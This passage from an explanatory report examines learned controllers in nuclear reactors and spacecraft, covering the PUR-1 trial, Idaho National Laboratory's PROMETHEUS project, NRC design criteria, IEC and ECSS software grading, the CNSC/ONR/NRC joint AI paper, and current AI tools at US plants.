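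PUR-1 is also very small. It produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat and sits in an open pool of water. By the percentages given earlier, its decay heat just after shutdown is at most about 700 watts, less than an electric kettle uses. Stopping the chain reaction is therefore almost enough to make the reactor safe, much as switching off the wheels was for InnoCube.

The reactor's low power also limits what the trial can show. The core hardly warms up and produces very little xenon, so the two effects that complicate load following are almost absent. The trial does include delayed neutrons, real equipment and the delays of a long-distance link. A successful run is therefore evidence that a learned model can help control a real chain reaction over a network, but not that it could follow demand for two days at a power station. No published account seems to describe a learned controller moving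 the rods of a commercial reactor.

### PROMETHEUS

Idaho National Laboratory's largest plan in this field is PROMETHEUS. On 7 January 2026, the laboratory's director, John Wagner, described it to the US House of Representatives as the first demonstration of an autonomous reactor. The trade magazine POWER quoted him as saying the reactor would be "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". He said the approach could make schedules up to five times faster.

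The plan looked more cautious by 17 February, when the laboratory announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. ExecutiveGov's *INL, NVIDIA Partner to Advance AI-Driven Nuclear Deployment* reports targets of making schedules at least twice as fast and cutting operating costs by more than 50 per cent, with people remaining involved in the AI's work. Most of the tasks announced then concerned design, licensing, construction and faster simulation.

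World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy selected the project on 22 July for 60 million dollars over three years, though the department still had to negotiate terms before paying anything. The project's 32 partners had also raised more than 200 million dollars as industry's share of the costs and 30 million in capital. The article describes AI that helps to operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows", but it does not report that AI has operated any reactor.

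The PUR-1 trial, announced nine days before the selection, came from the same laboratory. But it adjusted an existing reactor under conventional protection, which is far from the AI-designed and AI-operated reactor Wagner described.

Two other reactors, NRAD and MARVEL, will supply PROMETHEUS with measurements for checking digital models, according to POWER. NRAD is a 300-kilowatt research reactor that already operates in Idaho. MARVEL is a planned microreactor that should generate 85 kilowatts of electricity. In February, the laboratory expected to connect it to a small local grid in late 2027 or early 2028. The measurements would address one weakness of the simulation studies, but two small reactors cannot provide the missing data on accidents at large ones.

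## What regulators and space agencies allow

In late 2026 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, still judged learned controllers by rules written for conventional equipment and human operators. European space projects had guidance on machine learning but no binding standard. The nuclear and space fields both grade a function by how much harm its failure could cause, so the same neural network may be acceptable in one job and almost impossible to approve in another.

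### Grading by consequence

The NRC classes equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it to keep the cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down, or limit a release of radioactivity during the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. The protection system is safety-related, but the system that adjusts power in normal operation usually isn't, because the protection system deals with its failures.

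Many other countries use the categories of the international standard IEC 61226. The standard puts functions with a main role in safety in category A, functions that support those in category B, and functions with an indirect role in category C. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list one software standard for category A and another for B and C. A network that adjusts power would therefore be subject to lighter requirements than one that controls when the reactor shuts down.

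ECSS, the European space standards body, sorts software into four categories by how severe the effects of a failure could be. A failure in category A could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone. A failure in category B could mean losing the mission, one in C could seriously degrade it, and one in D would have minor effects.

NASA grades software mainly by its purpose. Class A is for crewed spaceflight, class B for uncrewed spacecraft, and the lower classes for mission support, research and office work. Engineers decide separately whether the software is safety-critical. If it is, NASA requires the strictest form of code coverage described earlier. Tests of a neural network could meet that requirement while leaving its behaviour almost untested.

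None of these grades depends on the technique. InnoCube's network would probably belong in a low ECSS category because the satellite can tumble without harm. The same network would be in category B if it steered a lander, and could be in category A if it steered a crewed capsule.

### What the US design criteria would demand

The NRC's General Design Criteria date from 1971 and apply to water-cooled power reactors. They do not mention AI, so the last column of the table is an inference.

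| Criterion | Requirement | Consequence for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 21: reliability and testing | No single failure disables protection, and staff can test each channel while the reactor runs | The weights must stay frozen, so that each test has a known right answer |
| 22: independence | Accidents, maintenance and similar conditions do not disable the redundant channels, and designers use diverse methods where practical | Copies of one network add no diversity |
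| 23: failure modes | Disconnection or loss of power leads to a safe or otherwise acceptable state | A conventional check must catch dead inputs |
| 24: separation | A failure in the control system, or in a part it shares with protection, leaves a complete protection system | A learned controller needs its own sensors, or protection needs a spare channel |
| 25: control malfunctions | Protection keeps the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls | Engineers must analyse the worst command the network could send |

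The criteria require "high functional reliability" but don't specify a number. The NRC relies mainly on its policy on common-cause failures to address errors that every copy of a network shares.

Dead inputs are a particular problem because a network turns any input into a command. Many plant sensors report on a scale from 4 to 20 milliamps, so that a broken cable, which carries no current, cannot be mistaken for a low reading. If software rescales the signal without checking for this, zero current becomes −25 per cent of the sensor's range. A network not trained on such values might issue any command. A conventional threshold check can detect a current well below 4 milliamps and put that channel into its shutdown state.

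The separation rule affects how many sensors a plant needs. Suppose the protection system has three power detectors and shuts the reactor down when any two read too high. If the learned controller shares one of them and that detector sticks at a normal reading, both of the others must work, so one more failure would disable protection. With four detectors, any two of the remaining three could still trigger a shutdown, so the system would tolerate another failure. The owner must therefore install a fourth detector or give the controller its own.

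Criterion 25 is the most favourable to learned control. It requires the protection system to cope with malfunctions of the control system, so an owner does not have to prove that a network will never withdraw a rod by mistake. But the analysis is harder if the network commands both the rods and the boron in the water, because one bad output could then raise the reactivity in two ways at once, and the protection system would have to cope with the combination. Separate hardware limits on the rods and the boron would reduce the reactivity that one bad output could add.

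### Who may move the controls

Under the NRC's rules, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls, defined as equipment that directly affects its reactivity or power. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

These rules apply to people, and many reactors already have automatic rod control that licensed operators supervise, so the NRC would probably treat a learned controller as plant equipment that needs approval rather than as an unlicensed operator. The supervisory controller that Lim and colleagues simulated, which set power targets once a month, would fit the rules quite easily if an operator approved each schedule. A system that followed grid demand minute by minute would fit less well, because no operator could meaningfully approve every change.

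The NRC wrote Part 53, its new set of licensing rules, to suit reactors of any design. For plants whose safety does not depend on operators' actions during an accident, the October 2024 draft created a lighter kind of operator licence, under which the owner trains and qualifies the operators instead of the NRC examining each one. The draft also allowed a reactor to follow demand automatically, provided that an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter limits than usual could block any demand that threatened safe operation. A learned controller could therefore have adjusted the power under those conditions, but licensed people would still have been responsible for the controls.

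### The three regulators' paper

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, so a developer cannot earn a licence by following it. They also warn that one country's approval of an AI use will not bind the others.

The paper sorts uses of AI by the significance of a failure and by how much the AI decides.

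| | A person decides, with help from AI | AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | More freedom to deploy | Owners must maintain the model and control changes to it |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | People must check each output thoroughly, as in the design of safety systems | The AI must work, or a more robust system must limit the harm, as in control and protection algorithms |

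The regulators distinguish automation from autonomy. A protection system that acts at fixed limits is automation, because people wrote its rules in advance. An autonomous system responds to situations that nobody programmed it to handle. A neural network with frozen weights is hard to classify because its calculation is fixed, but nobody listed the situations it will meet.

Human review does not remove all the risk, because one AI tool may serve many reactors. If it gives the same bad maintenance advice about safety equipment at 20 plants, staff at all of them may accept it. For some uses, the regulators expect failure to have such serious consequences that an owner would struggle to justify AI at all. They see a better case for using AI to reduce an existing danger, such as by taking over hazardous work in a sealed glove box to spare workers a radiation dose.

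Much of the advice on architecture is to keep AI within conventional limits. If every output within those limits is safe, the owner can rely on them rather than on the network. For a reactor, the limits have to cover the combined effect of the commands as well as each command. A slow rod motor makes any single command harmless, but a long series of rod withdrawals can still add a dangerous amount of reactivity.

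The regulators also suggest dividing a large AI system into modules so that engineers can trace a fault to one of them. Reusing a module elsewhere requires a new assessment. In one of their examples, a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building is moved to a room full of safety equipment, where conditions may differ from those in its training data.

Reactor operators can memorise the logic of their control circuits and notice when one misbehaves, often by comparing instruments, but they cannot do this with a neural network. The regulators expect some operators to second-guess a good system and others to trust it so completely that they stop checking. They want designers to decide in advance how people will notice that someone needs to step in, how that person will take control, and when the AI may take it back.

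Handover could be difficult even when the AI has made no mistake. Suppose a learned controller holds the power steady for six hours by gradually withdrawing rods as xenon builds up. The power reading stays normal, so the operator may not notice the trend. If the controller then fails, the operator takes over a reactor whose rods can't be withdrawn much further. An alarm on the remaining rod travel would help more than an explanation of how the network works.

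After deployment, owners should watch for two kinds of drift. The incoming data may stop resembling the training data, or the plant may change so that the model no longer describes it, as when a reactor's fuel ages. Retraining can correct either but may introduce new errors. The regulators therefore expect AI to need more frequent maintenance than conventional software, which is a problem for a plant if each new version needs weeks of testing.

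CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. This is too sweeping for a frozen network that acts on demand, because realistic random tests and the zero-failure formula can put an upper limit on that probability. It is much fairer for a network that keeps learning, or where nobody knows how often each situation occurs. The regulators also conclude that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems, which is sound for any system with a large and poorly known range of inputs.

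For now, the regulators advise owners to start from existing nuclear standards and identify where these do not fit. For example, an owner who wanted AI to advise control room staff would apply the standards for control rooms and software, list what they do not cover, and add protections for those gaps. The regulators did not expect agreed standards for AI in nuclear plants in the near future.

### The European handbook and the standard to come

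ECSS published its machine learning handbook on 15 November 2024. Airbus led the working group, whose members included ESA and the French and German space agencies, according to ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*. The ECSS handbook gives guidelines to support the ECSS standards but adds no requirements. It covers every software category except A, so it gives no guidance on functions whose failure could kill someone.

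For the other categories, each project has to define its own requirements, because the standard ones do not suit learning systems. This gives a small satellite team a lot of freedom, but a company that sells the same controller to two missions may have to negotiate a separate set of evidence with each.

The handbook concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data without known answers. This scope includes networks that imitate an optimiser's recorded decisions, like those trained on the Framatome simulator. Reinforcement learning, which produced most of the spacecraft controllers described earlier, falls outside the handbook's stated focus.

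The difference matters because much of the handbook's guidance is about selecting and checking training data. An engineer can inspect 80,000 recorded decisions for errors and missing situations before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the network creates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the engineer has to examine the simulator and the reward instead. InnoCube's team adopted the handbook's safety cage, which works with either method.

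ECSS plans a binding standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on the engineering and verification of machine learning software. In October 2025, it listed the standard among new documents in production or planned (ECSS, 2025). The standard is not in the list of published standards on ECSS's *Space engineering* page, which carries a notice dated June 2026.

According to ECSS's *News archive*, a security standard was published five months after its public review ended, the machine learning handbook after 13 months, and the latest revision of the general software standard after almost 28. The archive lists no public review of the new standard, so publication before 2027 looks unlikely. The verification project that ESA is funding is also meant to extend the handbook and prepare for an industry-wide standard.

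Until then, the general software standard applies. ECSS (2025) specifies what developers must accomplish but not how they organise the work. This permits a neural network in principle, but developers must work out what evidence would satisfy requirements written for conventional code.

### What US plants use now

AI entered American nuclear plants as a document search tool. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) described a tool at California's Diablo Canyon plant that helped workers search millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced on 18 August that a later assistant, NIVA, was available to commercial plants across North America. NIVA cites source records in its answers and searches reports of past events at other plants. A module to guide troubleshooting was still in development.

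According to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report, companies had offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year, and most had accepted. The work it describes is mostly paperwork, such as preparing documents for the government and looking up how staff solved an earlier problem. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant, even in the long term.

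On 30 July, Nuclearn (2026) announced a tool that goes beyond documents, combining sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms. It said that several plants were already using the tool, which advises people but does not control equipment. Nuclearn, which sells the tool, claims that it speeds up diagnosis but gives no error rates.

Under the three regulators' scheme, a document search has little effect on safety until someone acts on the answer. If an engineer uses the answer to choose a setting for an emergency pump, an error could have a large effect on safety. There is time to check the answer, but the engineer has to open NIVA's references to do so. An alarm tool that wrongly dismissed a real fault would be more dangerous, because an engineer who accepts that an alarm is false has little reason to look further.

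### The argument over looser rules

Developers' strongest complaint about operator rules concerns small reactors. NRC rules require two senior operators and two operators on each shift at a single operating reactor. Covering those four posts day and night takes about 20 people, allowing for leave and training. If each costs 200,000 dollars a year, the total is 4 million. At 90 per cent output, that adds about 50 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant but about 100 dollars at a 5-megawatt reactor, which could make the small reactor too expensive to sell.

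This is a good argument for smaller crews where a reactor can shut down and cool itself without help. But the argument depends on the reactor's physics, so it is weak evidence on whether a neural network should run the reactor. Conventional automation might work just as well.

Some American officials want to go much further. In December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy described a future in which AI designs, builds and runs nuclear plants, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. One of his slides put human intervention at under 5 per cent during normal operation. A critic quoted in the article called the claims "quite concerning". The percentage is a poor measure of safety because it covers only normal operation, while safety depends on whether a capable person is available in the few hours when something goes wrong.

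Lauderdale told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the industry cannot meet its goals without generative AI to extend what its workers can do. He wants AI to help workers with their tasks and is not asking for permission to replace operators.

In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf criticise plans to speed up nuclear licensing by having language models write the documents. This practice could also affect reactor control, because if a model leaves a fault out of a safety analysis, engineers may build a protection system that does not cover it. Guerra and Khlaaf also see a possible conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that will power their data centres.

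Some researchers who develop these tools also want firm limits. Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory told Reuters Events that AI should not make decisions with serious consequences and that people should stay involved in them (*AI gains ground in nuclear industry*).

The safety engineers have the stronger argument about control for now, because no published account describes a learned controller running a commercial reactor. But if owners may not try one without evidence, that evidence has to come from somewhere other than commercial reactors.

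### Test data from government reactors

Government test reactors are one possible source of data. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse analysis and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and Defense when they apply for a commercial licence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that supporters, including the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents feared the rule would weaken civilian oversight, partly because some of the military data might be secret. They also pointed out that the departments may accept different risks from those allowed at a commercial plant.

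An autonomous design could benefit from the rule, although the rule does not appear to be aimed at AI. A company could run a learned controller on a demonstration reactor, perhaps under a programme like PROMETHEUS, and include the records in its application. The company would still have to meet every NRC requirement, and the NRC added wording to make clear that safety standards would not change.

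Such records would be most useful for checking a simulator against a real reactor, but would show much less about rare failures. By the zero-failure formula, a year without a dangerous failure shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below three a year. Even ten identical reactors would need three years without a dangerous failure to support a claim of one failure in ten years, the least that Britain's regulator accepts without stronger evidence. If the company retrained the network during that time, much of the record would no longer count.

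The NRC says it will review each application independently, which requires people who can judge unfamiliar evidence. FedScoop reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. A new reviewer may struggle to tell whether a learned controller performed well for a year because the network was good or because the reactor was never seriously disturbed.
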